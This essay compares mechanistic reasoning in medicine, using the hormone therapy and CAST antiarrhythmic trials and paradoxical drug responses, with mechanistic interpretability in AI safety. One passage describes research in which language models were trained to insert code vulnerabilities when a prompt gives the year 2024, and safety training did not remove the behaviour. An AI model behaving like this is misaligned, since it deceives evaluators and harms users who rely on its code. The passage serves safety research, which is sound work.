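# Incomplete mechanisms and paradoxical responses: the limits of mechanistic reasoning in medicine and in AI interpretability

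## What is mechanistic reasoning, and why does evidence-based medicine rank it low?

In medicine, mechanistic reasoning means predicting what a treatment will do from knowledge of how the body works. A doctor who knows that a drug makes blood less likely to clot, and that clots cause strokes, may conclude that the drug prevents strokes. Doctors long considered such reasoning, together with their own experience, enough to choose treatments. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, gave priority to studies of patients, in large part because predictions from mechanisms had often been wrong. A similar question about how far to trust mechanistic reasoning has since come up in artificial intelligence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and many hope to use these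 explanations to predict how a system will behave in untested situations. Whether medicine's distrust of mechanistic reasoning should extend to interpretability depends on the reasons for that distrust.

### Mechanisms, and inferences from them

Philosophers of science have defined "mechanism" in several ways. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define it as entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a start to a finish. Stuart Glennan defines it as a complex system whose parts interact according to causal laws. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) compare these and other definitions and argue that the choice hardly matters for medicine, because under any of them a mechanism has to do something before knowledge of it can support a prediction. A workable common definition is that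 a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some effect. Examples include the heart as a pump and the liver as a remover of toxins.

Mechanistic reasoning uses knowledge of mechanisms to support a claim about treatment. Much of the later debate relies on a definition by Jeremy Howick, a philosopher at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) defines it as a chain or web of inference that links an intervention, through the relevant mechanisms, to a patient-relevant outcome, which is one that matters to the patient, such as living longer or feeling better. Doctors often substitute a surrogate outcome that is more convenient to measure, such as a heart rhythm or a cholesterol level. A chain of inference that stops at a surrogate does not yet link the intervention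 to a patient-relevant outcome.

Howick's main illustration is hormone replacement therapy, in which women take oestrogen after the menopause. The reasoning that it would protect the heart was roughly as follows. The body absorbs the swallowed drug, distributes it, chemically alters it and eventually excretes it. While in the body, the oestrogen binds to receptors on various cells, which lowers blood fat, widens the blood vessels and makes clotting less likely. These effects should lead to fewer heart attacks and strokes, and so fewer deaths.

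Howick insists that even if every statement in that account about receptors, fats and vessels were true, the account would not be evidence that the treatment works. Oestrogen might also act on the heart by a route that the account leaves out, or one of the listed mechanisms might respond to the drug in an unexpected way. To count as evidence, an inference to the outcome must start from all the relevant mechanisms and knowledge of what the intervention does to each of them.

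In *Mechanisms in clinical practice*, Tonelli and Williamson (2020) defend the use of mechanisms at the bedside. They draw a related distinction between evidence that a mechanism exists or has certain features, which they call "mechanistic evidence", and what people conclude from it, which they call "mechanistic reasoning". Someone can reason badly from a mechanism supported by excellent evidence, or carefully from one with hardly any. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* excludes the second case by definition, because it requires mechanistic reasoning to start from evidence of the mechanism rather than from a psychologically compelling story.

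### Studies that treat the body as a black box

The alternative to mechanistic reasoning is evidence from what Howick calls comparative clinical studies. Some people get the intervention, others do not, and the investigators compare the two groups' outcomes. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would readily explain, the study counts as evidence that the intervention had an effect. The study shows little about how the intervention produced that effect, which Howick describes as a black box. A treatment can therefore pass this kind of test before anyone knows how it works. For example, doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain.

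Studies of this kind also supported hormone therapy. In 1987 Petitti, Perlman and Sidney compared the records of 2,656 women who took oestrogen with those of 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more, and found that the women on oestrogen seemed to die less often from every cause except cancer. These results were consistent with the mechanistic reasoning, and for a decade professional organisations advised doctors to encourage the treatment. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, then found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and possibly an increase.

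Differences between the women who took hormones and those who did not probably explain the earlier findings. Howick notes that in the earlier research, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Oestrogen presumably does not prevent homicide, so the two groups must have differed in ways unrelated to the drug. Researchers can correct for some such differences, such as smoking, but not for those they have not thought of. Randomly assigning large numbers of people makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in either kind. Some researchers still defend a benefit for women between 50 and 59, because many of the trial's participants were over 60. Howick leaves that question open but holds that the trial settles the matter for the older women.

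The mechanistic reasoning failed in this episode, but so did the non-randomised studies. This suggests that a plausible mechanism and a weak study can agree with each other and both be wrong.

### From the 1992 manifesto to GRADE

*Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992), the movement's founding statement, is a paper on how to teach young doctors. It opens with a trainee whose 43-year-old patient has just had his first seizure and wants to know the chance of another. Under the old approach, a senior colleague tells her that the risk is high but cannot put a number on it. Under the new one, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a literature search and learns that between 43% and 51% of such patients have another seizure within a year, and that the risk falls below 20% after eighteen months without one.

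The paper then contrasts two sets of assumptions. Under the older one, knowledge of disease mechanisms was a sufficient guide to practice. Under the newer one, mechanisms are "necessary but insufficient guides", because the rationales that follow from them may be incorrect and lead to false predictions about tests and treatments. Later summaries of the movement tend to drop the word "necessary", but the Working Group held that doctors need to understand the body to judge whether a trial's result applies to a patient who was, say, too old or too sick to qualify for it. It also held that doctors have to fall back on biology where good studies are missing. No trial had shown that doctors trained in the new way had healthier patients, so the group's members also argued for their approach from a rationale they found compelling, and added that compelling rationales had often proved misleading.

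Over the following years, methodologists turned this attitude into explicit rankings of evidence, usually called hierarchies. Systematic reviews of good randomised trials generally rank at the top, with non-randomised studies below them. According to Tonelli and Williamson, a 2002 users' guide put mechanistic understanding on the lowest tier.

The most influential successor is GRADE, a scheme for rating the evidence behind medical guidelines. By the time Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) described it in *GRADE*, published in the *British Medical Journal*, more than 25 organisations had adopted it, including the World Health Organization. It has four levels of quality, from "high", where further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimated effect, to "very low", where any estimate is very uncertain. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high but can be rated down for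 five reasons: flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, reporting bias, and indirectness. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, starts at low. It can be rated up if the effect is very large, if bigger doses go with bigger effects, or if all the plausible biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

This scale leaves out mechanistic evidence, which Howick takes as a sign of how little the movement values it. His reading is reasonable but incomplete, since mechanisms arguably still affect ratings through "indirectness". Guyatt and colleagues give the example of two drugs that regulators licensed because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and that later proved to increase sudden deaths. By GRADE's standards, the evidence for these drugs had been low quality from the start, because heartbeats are only indirect evidence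 about survival. Calling evidence indirect in this way means doubting a link in a mechanistic chain. Raters can therefore use knowledge of mechanisms to mark evidence down, but GRADE has no rule for marking it up when the chain is sound.

### Why so low?

Evidence-based medicine ranks mechanistic reasoning low partly because of its track record. *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence* (Aronson, 2016) describes how Dr Benjamin Spock reasoned that a baby lying on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die, and so advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Parents followed the advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Aronson considers mechanisms a good source of hypotheses, but he objects that people acted on Spock's hypothesis before anyone had checked whether the predicted benefit occurred.

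Using trial results to show that mechanistic predictions failed assumes that the trials were right. Howick admits that this is circular and looks for independent grounds. One is the homicide figures, which cast doubt on the older hormone studies without relying on the trial that overturned them. Another is that methodologists had spent decades working out how comparative studies go wrong and what to do about it, but had done almost no such work on mechanistic reasoning. This second ground would no longer hold if someone developed the missing standards.

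Howick also names two difficulties with mechanisms themselves. They are hard to identify in full, and even known mechanisms can behave unpredictably under treatment, so that a drug sometimes worsens the condition it is meant to relieve. He does not conclude that mechanistic reasoning is worthless. A year earlier, in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), he, Glasziou and Aronson had argued that bad mechanistic reasoning is unreliable in the same way as bad trials, and that good mechanistic reasoning should count as evidence that a treatment works. Other philosophers go further and hold, as Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, that a causal claim in medicine normally needs evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism.

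### What interpretability researchers look at

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. The developers therefore specify how the network learns but have much less control over what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the resulting gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

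Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that works through a text in small pieces called tokens. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer leaves the existing numbers in place and adds something to them. Apart from some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

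where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state that the layer receives and $h'_\ell$ is that state after the attention term has gone in. The attention part mainly moves information from one position in the text to another. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position, and often seems to retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a prediction of the next token. Because the layers add their contributions together, a researcher can ask what any one component contributed, and can take that contribution out.

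A model's activations are the numbers inside it at a given moment. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because the same one may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that they take to represent something, such as a concept. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature accompany its concept and that changing the feature also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular task. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads (subunits of the attention part) that together let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt.

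Researchers test claims of this kind by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they remove or neutralise a component and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it more or less likely to refuse requests. Both are interventions in the medical sense, except that the outcome is a model's output instead of a patient's health. The survey defines a mechanism as an organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. With little rewording, this definition would also describe a mechanism in the heart.

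### The safety argument

Evaluators usually check an AI system in a way closer to the black-box approach, by giving the model a finite set of inputs and recording what it does. Strictly, this resembles a clinical trial only when they also run a comparison, such as between a model before and after safety training. Even with a comparison, a test covers only the inputs in it, and two models that answer all of them identically may work quite differently inside.

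Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An evaluator whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

A safety argument from mechanisms is meant to cover inputs that the evaluator did not test. Its premises are that the model behaved acceptably in tests, that analysis of its internals has identified the mechanism responsible, and that the same mechanism will operate on untested inputs and nothing else in the model will override it there. The conclusion is that the good behaviour will persist. According to Barez and colleagues, mechanistic methods are most needed for purposes such as providing guarantees that must hold beyond the evaluated inputs and showing that a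 model lacks some dangerous capability.

This is mechanistic reasoning in Howick's sense because it infers an outcome nobody has observed from known workings, and it can fail at the same points as the medical reasoning did. For example, a feature that seems to track deception is a surrogate, so a low reading is reassuring only if low readings go with honest conduct in the cases that matter.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicians because, when they have access to a model's internals, they can read every activation and rerun the same input with one component removed. But this access does not by itself show which components matter for a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues concede that an analysis may capture one causal pathway and miss others that contribute, which makes it hard to tell whether that pathway is enough to produce the behaviour or does so only jointly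 with others.

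## How does a prediction fail when part of the mechanism is unknown?

A prediction from mechanisms can fail even if every step in the reasoning is correct, because the treatment may also affect the outcome by a route that nobody has listed. The standard example is the drugs that doctors gave heart attack survivors to keep their hearts in rhythm. Guyatt and colleagues cited two of them, encainide and flecainide, as an example of indirect evidence. The trial that ended this practice is unusually informative because its design ensured that most of the reasoning held for every participant.

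### The reasoning for antiarrhythmic drugs

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide make these beats rarer by blocking channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells. The heart needs this flow of sodium to start and spread the electrical signal for each beat.

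Howick and colleagues break the reasoning into steps. The body absorbs the drug and carries it to the heart, where it changes the heart's electrical activity and makes the extra beats less frequent. Fewer extra beats should then reduce sudden deaths, presumably because the heart is less likely to stop supplying the vital organs with blood.

The evidence was much stronger for some of these stages than for others. Pharmacologists often understand absorption and distribution well, and doctors could check the effect on extra beats in each patient with a portable heart recorder. But the step from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths rested mainly on a correlation. Patients with many extra beats died more often, but the beats might only have been a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them would not prevent any deaths.

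Earlier trials gave little reason for confidence in that last step. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reproduces the trial's registry entry, which reviews them. Beta-blockers were the only antiarrhythmic drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and their other effects might explain the benefit. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit, and several had shown no favourable trend. But most of these trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, so a believer in the drugs could reasonably discount them. According to Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed the drugs without verified evidence that they reduced the risk of sudden death.

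### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that a larger trial was feasible but was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial started enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Participants had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

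Before randomisation, doctors openly tried the drugs on every patient and adjusted the dose. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the design, says patients could continue only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 had passed it. Those who passed were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

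The investigators had therefore checked the early steps of the reasoning in each patient. The drug had reached the heart and suppressed the extra beats. If suppressing them saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

*Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first account of the results, covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 1,727 patients, 1,455 were in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo, and the other 272 were in a separate comparison for a third drug, moricizine. (Howick and colleagues put the total at 1,827, but the trial report and the registry both give 1,727.) Among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 33 (4.5%) died of an arrhythmia or had a nonfatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 (1.2%) of the 725 on placebo. Deaths from any cause numbered 56 (7.7%) on the drugs and 22 (3.0%) on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times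 as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), with about one additional death for every 22 patients treated.

The investigators stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) gives final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, which differ little from the earlier totals. The trial continued with moricizine until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part too because of excess deaths.

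### How large was the missing pathway?

Suppose the reasoning was correct but incomplete, and suppressing extra beats did by itself prevent a third of deaths, a figure assumed only for this calculation. The death rate on the drugs should then have been 2.0%, two thirds of the 3.0% placebo rate, or about 15 deaths among 730 patients. Since 56 patients died, the drugs must have caused roughly 41 deaths by some other route while preventing about 7. The unlisted pathway would have been more than five times as strong as the one doctors were relying on.

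More generally, if $b$ is the share of deaths that suppression prevents, the death rate due to other pathways is

$$h = r_{\text{drug}} - (1-b)\,r_{\text{placebo}}$$

where the two $r$ terms are the observed death rates. For $b = 1/3$, $h$ is about 5.6 percentage points. For $b = 0$, meaning that extra beats are a harmless sign of damage, it is still 4.6 points, or about 34 deaths. So the failure can't have been only that doctors mistook a sign for a cause. In that case the drugs would have made no difference, and the two groups would have died at similar rates. There had to be a harmful pathway, and the more good the suppression did, the more harm that pathway must have done to produce the same total.

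The trial can't show which value of $b$ is right, because it measures only the combined effect. Its estimate of that effect is also uncertain. But even at the lower end of the confidence interval, where the drugs raise the risk of death 1.6-fold, the hidden harm would be nearly three times the benefit, if the benefit is again assumed to be a third.

The missing pathway took much longer to identify. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reproduces the abstract of the 1991 final report. Arrhythmias killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 and 5. Non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder warning signs would have had nothing to notice. The investigators concluded that the mechanisms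 behind the excess deaths were unknown.

In 2014 the simulation study *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect* still called it controversial whether the drugs killed by weakening the heart's pumping or by provoking new arrhythmias. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*. In their view, the drugs slow the electrical signal, which helps dangerous rhythms take hold in heart muscle that is short of blood. Doctors could act on the death counts in 1989, decades before anyone could explain them with much confidence.

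### Hormone replacement therapy

The case for hormone therapy, which rested partly on its effect on blood fats, had a similar gap. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* reports and disputes the views of the philosopher Miriam Solomon. She accepts that the evidence for the effect on blood fats was strong, but thinks there was weak evidence, or perhaps none, for the effect on deaths, because nobody knew what else the hormones were doing that mattered to the heart.

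Unlike the antiarrhythmic drugs, hormone therapy seemed to have support for its last step from non-randomised studies, but a randomised trial contradicted them in 2002. Howick lists heart disease, stroke, dementia and breast cancer among the outcomes that looked worse on hormones. The women in this trial took oestrogen together with progestin, a second hormone, whereas the mechanistic account Howick describes covers only oestrogen. The progestin was therefore one possible source of effects missing from that account.

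The "timing hypothesis", that hormones protect the heart only in women aged 50 to 59, would reconcile the trial with the earlier evidence by adding an age condition to the original mechanism. The condition may be real, but its proponents put it forward to fit results they already had, so fitting them is weak support. A better test would be a randomised trial in which women start hormones soon after the menopause and the investigators count heart attacks and deaths. Howick noted in 2011 that many researchers questioned the hypothesis.

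### Why gaps are normal

Howick argues that medical knowledge usually has omissions like the ones in these two cases. His example is metabolism, the chemical processing that every swallowed drug goes through. He reproduces a small part of a metabolic chart that the drug company Roche published in 1993, and quotes three of the full chart's 49 explanatory notes. According to these notes, it is unknown whether a certain oxidation happens before or after another reaction, some microorganisms take a different route, and a reaction "may also occur" with a related compound. Howick reasons that because nobody knows the whole of metabolism, nobody can be sure which mechanisms a drug will activate, either directly or through the substances that the body turns it into.

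The conclusion is plausible, but the notes are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The first concerns a step in making chlorophyll, which humans don't produce, and the second is explicitly about microorganisms, so neither gap would affect a heart drug. The number of notes also doesn't measure how much is unknown, because some of them record facts. The antiarrhythmic trial supports Howick's point better. The drugs reached their intended site, but they caused harm there through an effect missing from the account of how they worked.

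Solomon's argument helps explain why people overlook such omissions. She writes that mechanistic accounts "often give an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". A mechanism may depend on underlying mechanisms, have others between its steps, or need unstated background conditions. Another mechanism may also take it over and produce a different result. The narrative doesn't show any of this. If a step were visibly missing between the drug and the extra beats, a researcher would know to look for it. But the antiarrhythmic account had no visible gap between the pill and the patient's survival, even though it omitted another route from the pill to the patient's death.

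This makes it hard to tell from an account of a mechanism whether the account is complete. Solomon's example is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which thick mucus clogs the lungs. As researchers learned more about its mechanisms, they found more interactions between them, and Solomon argues that this made it harder to infer from the mechanisms whether a treatment would work. If she is right, learning more about a mechanism doesn't show that the account is nearly complete, and an early, simple version may inspire the most confidence because it leaves so much out.

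Solomon concludes that mechanisms are useful for proposing treatments, but that evidence of whether the treatments work has to come from clinical studies. This goes further than her examples require. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* points out that she also says knowing more about mechanisms makes researchers more likely to predict accurately and avoid failures. If treatments with a well-understood mechanism succeed more often than others, then knowing the mechanism is some evidence that a treatment will work, though it may be far too weak to justify prescribing it. Cystic fibrosis also supports a more hopeful view than hers, since drugs that act on the faulty protein now help many patients, although it took trials to establish this. Other critics accept that mechanisms alone are unreliable and propose combining them with evidence of correlation.

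### Is it circular to trust the trial?

Treating the trials as showing what the drugs really did could be called circular. Howick answered this objection for hormone therapy by citing the homicide figures from the older studies. For the antiarrhythmic drugs, there is now independent evidence of another kind.

Wanner, Krafft and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging a Genetic Proxy*, studied a gene variant that slightly weakens the same sodium channels that the drugs block. People who inherit it in effect receive a mild version of the treatment from birth. In data on more than a million people, mostly from Finland and the United Kingdom, carriers died of arrhythmia at 0.65 times the rate of non-carriers, but their overall death rate was not clearly different. The study also examined 31,492 people who had had a heart attack, including 307 carriers. When the analysis was restricted to the early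 years after the attack, to imitate the trial, carriers died at 2.34 times the rate of non-carriers (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 4.43). The excess shrank among people who survived longer and was gone by about 15 years.

That figure is close to the trial's 2.5, and flaws in how the trial assigned patients or counted deaths could not have produced it. The evidence is limited, though, because there were few carriers, they did not die at a clearly higher rate over the whole follow-up after a heart attack, and the researchers knew the trial's result when they chose the period to examine. Still, the genetic data make it less likely that the trial's result was a fluke. They also suggest that the original reasoning was partly right, since weaker sodium channels went with fewer deaths from arrhythmia in the general population. The reasoning failed for people who had recently had a heart attack,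 the patients doctors were applying it to.

Tsiachris and colleagues question how far the trial's result extends. They report that eight in ten participants joined soon after their heart attack, and that relatively few had had their blood supply restored, 19% through a catheter and another 19% through bypass surgery. Guidelines nevertheless warned against these drugs in many other kinds of heart disease, for which there were no relevant data. Tsiachris and colleagues cite later studies in which flecainide did not seem to raise deaths in patients with stable disease. But in many of those studies doctors chose who got the drug, which is also what made the early research on hormones unreliable, and Tsiachris and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials. Even if flecainide proves safe for patients with stable disease, the prediction that failed in 1989 would still be wrong, because it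 was about recent heart attack survivors with extra beats.

### Are the failures typical?

Another objection is that people remember the failures and do not count the successes. Solomon writes of "countless examples" of treatments that made scientific sense and did nothing for patients. Howick lists bloodletting, bed rest as an aid to recovery, and growth hormone for patients whose bodies are breaking down their own tissue. Such examples do not give a failure rate without the total number of predictions.

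The distortion could be large. Suppose doctors make 100 predictions from mechanisms. Eighty are so obvious that nobody tests them in a trial, such as the prediction that fluids will help a dehydrated patient, and the other 20 are doubtful enough to test. If 4 of the obvious predictions and 10 of the doubtful ones are wrong, the failure rate is 50% in trials but 14% overall. A critic who looked only at the trials would greatly overestimate how often mechanistic reasoning fails.

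This objection is weaker than it seems, for two reasons. First, someone deciding whether to trust a new drug because of its mechanism needs to know how often predictions of that sort fail, and these belong with the doubtful twenty. Second, some apparent successes may be undetected failures. A list of successful mechanistic predictions drawn up in 1985 might well have included antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack, and for centuries such a list would have included bloodletting.

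Predictions of harm can also be wrong. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety, notes that unexpected trial results brought beta-blockers into wide use for heart failure. Doctors had avoided them for these patients because a drug that weakens the heartbeat seemed wrong for a failing heart. Such mistakes are probably underrepresented in the lists, because people usually don't try a treatment they expect to cause harm. A pathway left out of the prediction can also have a useful effect. Researchers developed sildenafil for heart and circulation problems, but the first clinical trials showed that it caused erections, and its maker then sold it for that purpose as Viagra.

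A fair count of failed mechanistic predictions would start with those that researchers wrote down before anyone knew the results. Clinical trial registries would be a natural source, since most new drugs enter human testing with a stated mechanism and a stated outcome. The count would need to separate drugs that failed because the biology was wrong from those that failed for other reasons, such as a poorly chosen dose or a company that ran out of money. Howick and Solomon argue from cases and give no failure rate, so their examples can't establish that mechanistic reasoning is usually wrong.

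The antiarrhythmic case shows that investigators can confirm the early steps of a mechanism in every patient and still be wrong about whether the treatment saves lives. How much this should worry a doctor depends on how much harm such errors do, as well as how often they happen. Howick cites an estimate that these drugs killed more people each year than died in action in the whole of the Vietnam War. Even if that estimate is several times too high, a method that is usually right could do more harm than good if its rare errors go unnoticed while millions of people take the drug.

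## Why can the same treatment help some patients and harm others?

The antiarrhythmic drugs killed some heart attack survivors by disturbing the rhythm that doctors wanted to steady. Howick calls such reversals paradoxical responses and treats them as a separate problem from unknown pathways. In these responses, a drug has one effect in some cases and the opposite in others, so it sometimes worsens the condition doctors prescribe it for.

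Ordinary side effects are easier to deal with than paradoxical responses, because once doctors know about a side effect, they can weigh it against the benefit. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects, but it did not make morning sickness worse. With a paradoxical response, the benefit itself is in doubt, because the drug may either improve or worsen the illness it is meant to treat.

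### Two routes to the opposite effect

Howick suggests that a drug can have opposite effects either because it activates different mechanisms in different cases or because the same mechanism responds to it differently. He does not work through an example of either, but the physiology of some well-known drugs provides examples.

Howick and colleagues mention that antiepileptic drugs can both prevent and cause seizures. The claim is correct, although the two papers they cite for it are about opioids and pain, and neurologists can explain part of it fairly well. Drugs such as tiagabine and vigabatrin raise the level of GABA, a chemical that makes nerve cells less likely to fire. When seizures start in one overactive patch of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, extra GABA tends to quieten that patch. In absence seizures, which make a child stare blankly for several seconds, the cortex and the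 thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, fire together in a slow rhythm. Relay cells in the thalamus have calcium channels that become ready to open only after a period of strong inhibition, and when the inhibition lifts, the cells fire in a burst. Extra GABA strengthens the inhibition, which can cause bigger bursts and more absence seizures.

This looks like Howick's first route, since different circuits produce the two kinds of seizure. But someone who described the drug's action only as "GABA inhibits nerve cells" would call it one mechanism with two responses. Howick accepts that people can describe a mechanism at different levels, so the route a case fits depends partly on how detailed the description is.

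Antiarrhythmic drugs are a clearer case of the second route. A heartbeat is an electrical wave that normally dies out, because the muscle it has just crossed can't fire again for a fraction of a second. Scar tissue from a heart attack can give the wave a loop to run around. It will keep circling only if the muscle ahead has recovered by the time the wave returns, so the loop must be longer than

$$\lambda = v \times r$$

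where $v$ is the speed of the signal and $r$ is the recovery time. Take invented but plausible values of 50 cm per second and 0.25 seconds. Then $\lambda$ is 12.5 cm, and a wave in a 10 cm loop runs into muscle that has not recovered and dies. Drugs like flecainide slow the signal a good deal and change the recovery time much less. If the speed drops to 30 cm per second, $\lambda$ falls to 7.5 cm, and the same 10 cm loop can now sustain a dangerous rhythm. In another patient the slowing may stop a wave that is already circling, because the signal fails altogether at a weak point in the loop. The drug blocks sodium channels in both patients, and the layout and condition of the muscle decide whether this ends an arrhythmia or starts one.

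Doctors had some warning of this. Howick and colleagues cite a 1981 paper on life-threatening fast rhythms in patients taking encainide as evidence that antiarrhythmic drugs can cause arrhythmias. That paper came out six years before the antiarrhythmic trial began enrolling. Yet in the same article they say that the drugs activated "an unsuspected mechanism". That seems too strong, because the danger had already been reported, though nobody knew how much it would matter in people who had recently had a heart attack.

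Aronson describes another antiarrhythmic, amiodarone, that seems to use both routes. It can leave the thyroid gland either underactive or overactive. The drug contains a lot of iodine, which the thyroid needs to make its hormones. A healthy thyroid reacts to excess iodine by cutting production for a while and then resuming. Some glands fail to resume, and the patient ends up with too little hormone. Other glands have regions that escape the normal controls, and these turn the extra iodine into too much hormone. Amiodarone also damages thyroid cells directly, keeps the hormone out of other cells and interferes with the enzymes that activate it. Aronson lists seven competing effects in all, and a doctor who knew all seven still could not work out from the list which way a particular patient's thyroid would go. Pharmacologists call this a bidirectional effect. It is not strictly a paradoxical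 response, because nobody takes amiodarone for a thyroid problem.

### How common are paradoxical responses?

Howick credits Manfred Hauben and Jeffrey Aronson with a list, published in 2006, of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition for which they are indicated. He cites a single page of the journal *Drug Safety*, page 970. The same issue carried abstracts from a conference in Liège, including one on page 952 by Gregoire, Pariente and Haramburu (2006), in *ISoP Annual Conference 'Joining Forces for Managing Risks'*, so the list was probably a conference abstract as well. The figure is hard to rely on because an abstract would have little room to explain how Hauben and Aronson searched or how good the evidence was for each drug.

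The number of drugs on the list doesn't tell us how often patients respond paradoxically, because a drug that makes one patient in 10,000 worse adds as much to the total as a drug that makes one in ten worse. The list supports the claim that paradoxical responses occur across many kinds of medicine, but it can't show that they are frequent enough to make most predictions from mechanisms unsafe.

*Paradoxical adverse drug reactions* (Hakimi, Petitpain and colleagues, 2020), a study of French reports of suspected drug reactions, describes paradoxical reactions as relatively rare. It defines them as reactions opposed to the drug's pharmacological effect, which differs somewhat from Howick's definition. It also points out that doctors may not report such a reaction because they can mistake it for a drug that isn't working or a disease that is getting worse. Doctors can just as easily make the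 opposite mistake and blame the drug for a decline that would have happened anyway, because epilepsy and depression fluctuate and patients often start a new drug when they are deteriorating. A doctor watching one patient usually can't tell whether the drug or the disease made the patient worse.

Comparing groups in a trial removes much of this problem, but the group totals can hide opposite effects in different patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate on a placebo, and 100 of 1,000 deteriorate on the drug. These totals would result if the drug did nothing, but also if it caused 40 patients to deteriorate and prevented 40 others from deteriorating.

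Investigators can sometimes identify which patients a treatment helps and which it harms. Howick and colleagues describe a European trial of an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. Over all patients, the operation appeared to raise mortality by about 0.5%, but when Peter Rothwell restricted the analysis to patients whose arteries were severely narrowed, it was beneficial. This makes sense because every patient bears the risk of surgery, but those most likely to have a stroke without it have the most to gain, so the same operation can do more harm than good in some patients and more good than harm in others.

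### Adding up opposing pathways

The philosopher Germund Hesslow gave the classic example of opposing pathways in *Two Notes on the Probabilistic Approach to Causality* (1976). The contraceptive pill can cause thrombosis, the formation of a clot in a blood vessel, but it also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. If the protective effect is stronger, women on the pill have fewer clots overall, even though the pill causes some of the clots they do have. Hesslow used the example to argue against theories on which a cause always makes its effect more likely.

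Howick cites Hesslow when he introduces paradoxical responses. The pill does not quite fit his definition, since doctors don't prescribe it to prevent thrombosis, but the structure is the same, and it is simple enough to calculate:

total effect = direct effect + effect through the intermediate step

The intermediate step here is pregnancy. Let $d$ be the number of cases that the pill adds directly per 10,000 women, $g$ the number that pregnancy adds per 10,000 pregnant women, and $p$ the share of women who would become pregnant without the pill. If the pill prevents every pregnancy, its total effect is

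$$T = d - p\,g$$

With invented numbers, let the pill add 5 cases and pregnancy 20.

| Share who would otherwise become pregnant | Direct effect | Effect through pregnancy | Total effect per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +5 | −16 | 11 fewer cases |
| 25% | +5 | −5 | no change |
| 5% | +5 | −1 | 4 more cases |

The sign changes where $p = d/g$, which is 25% here. The biology is the same in all three rows, and only the women's circumstances differ, which are not part of any description of how the pill affects blood.

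To tell whether the pill raises or lowers the risk, a researcher needs to know fairly exactly how large the two effects are, as well as which pathway is harmful and which is protective. Suppose the best studies show only that $d$ lies between 3 and 8 and $g$ between 10 and 30. The point where the sign changes could then be anywhere from 10% (3 divided by 30) to 80% (8 divided by 10). If half the women in a group would become pregnant, the pill might prevent cases or cause them, and the evidence about mechanisms would not show which.

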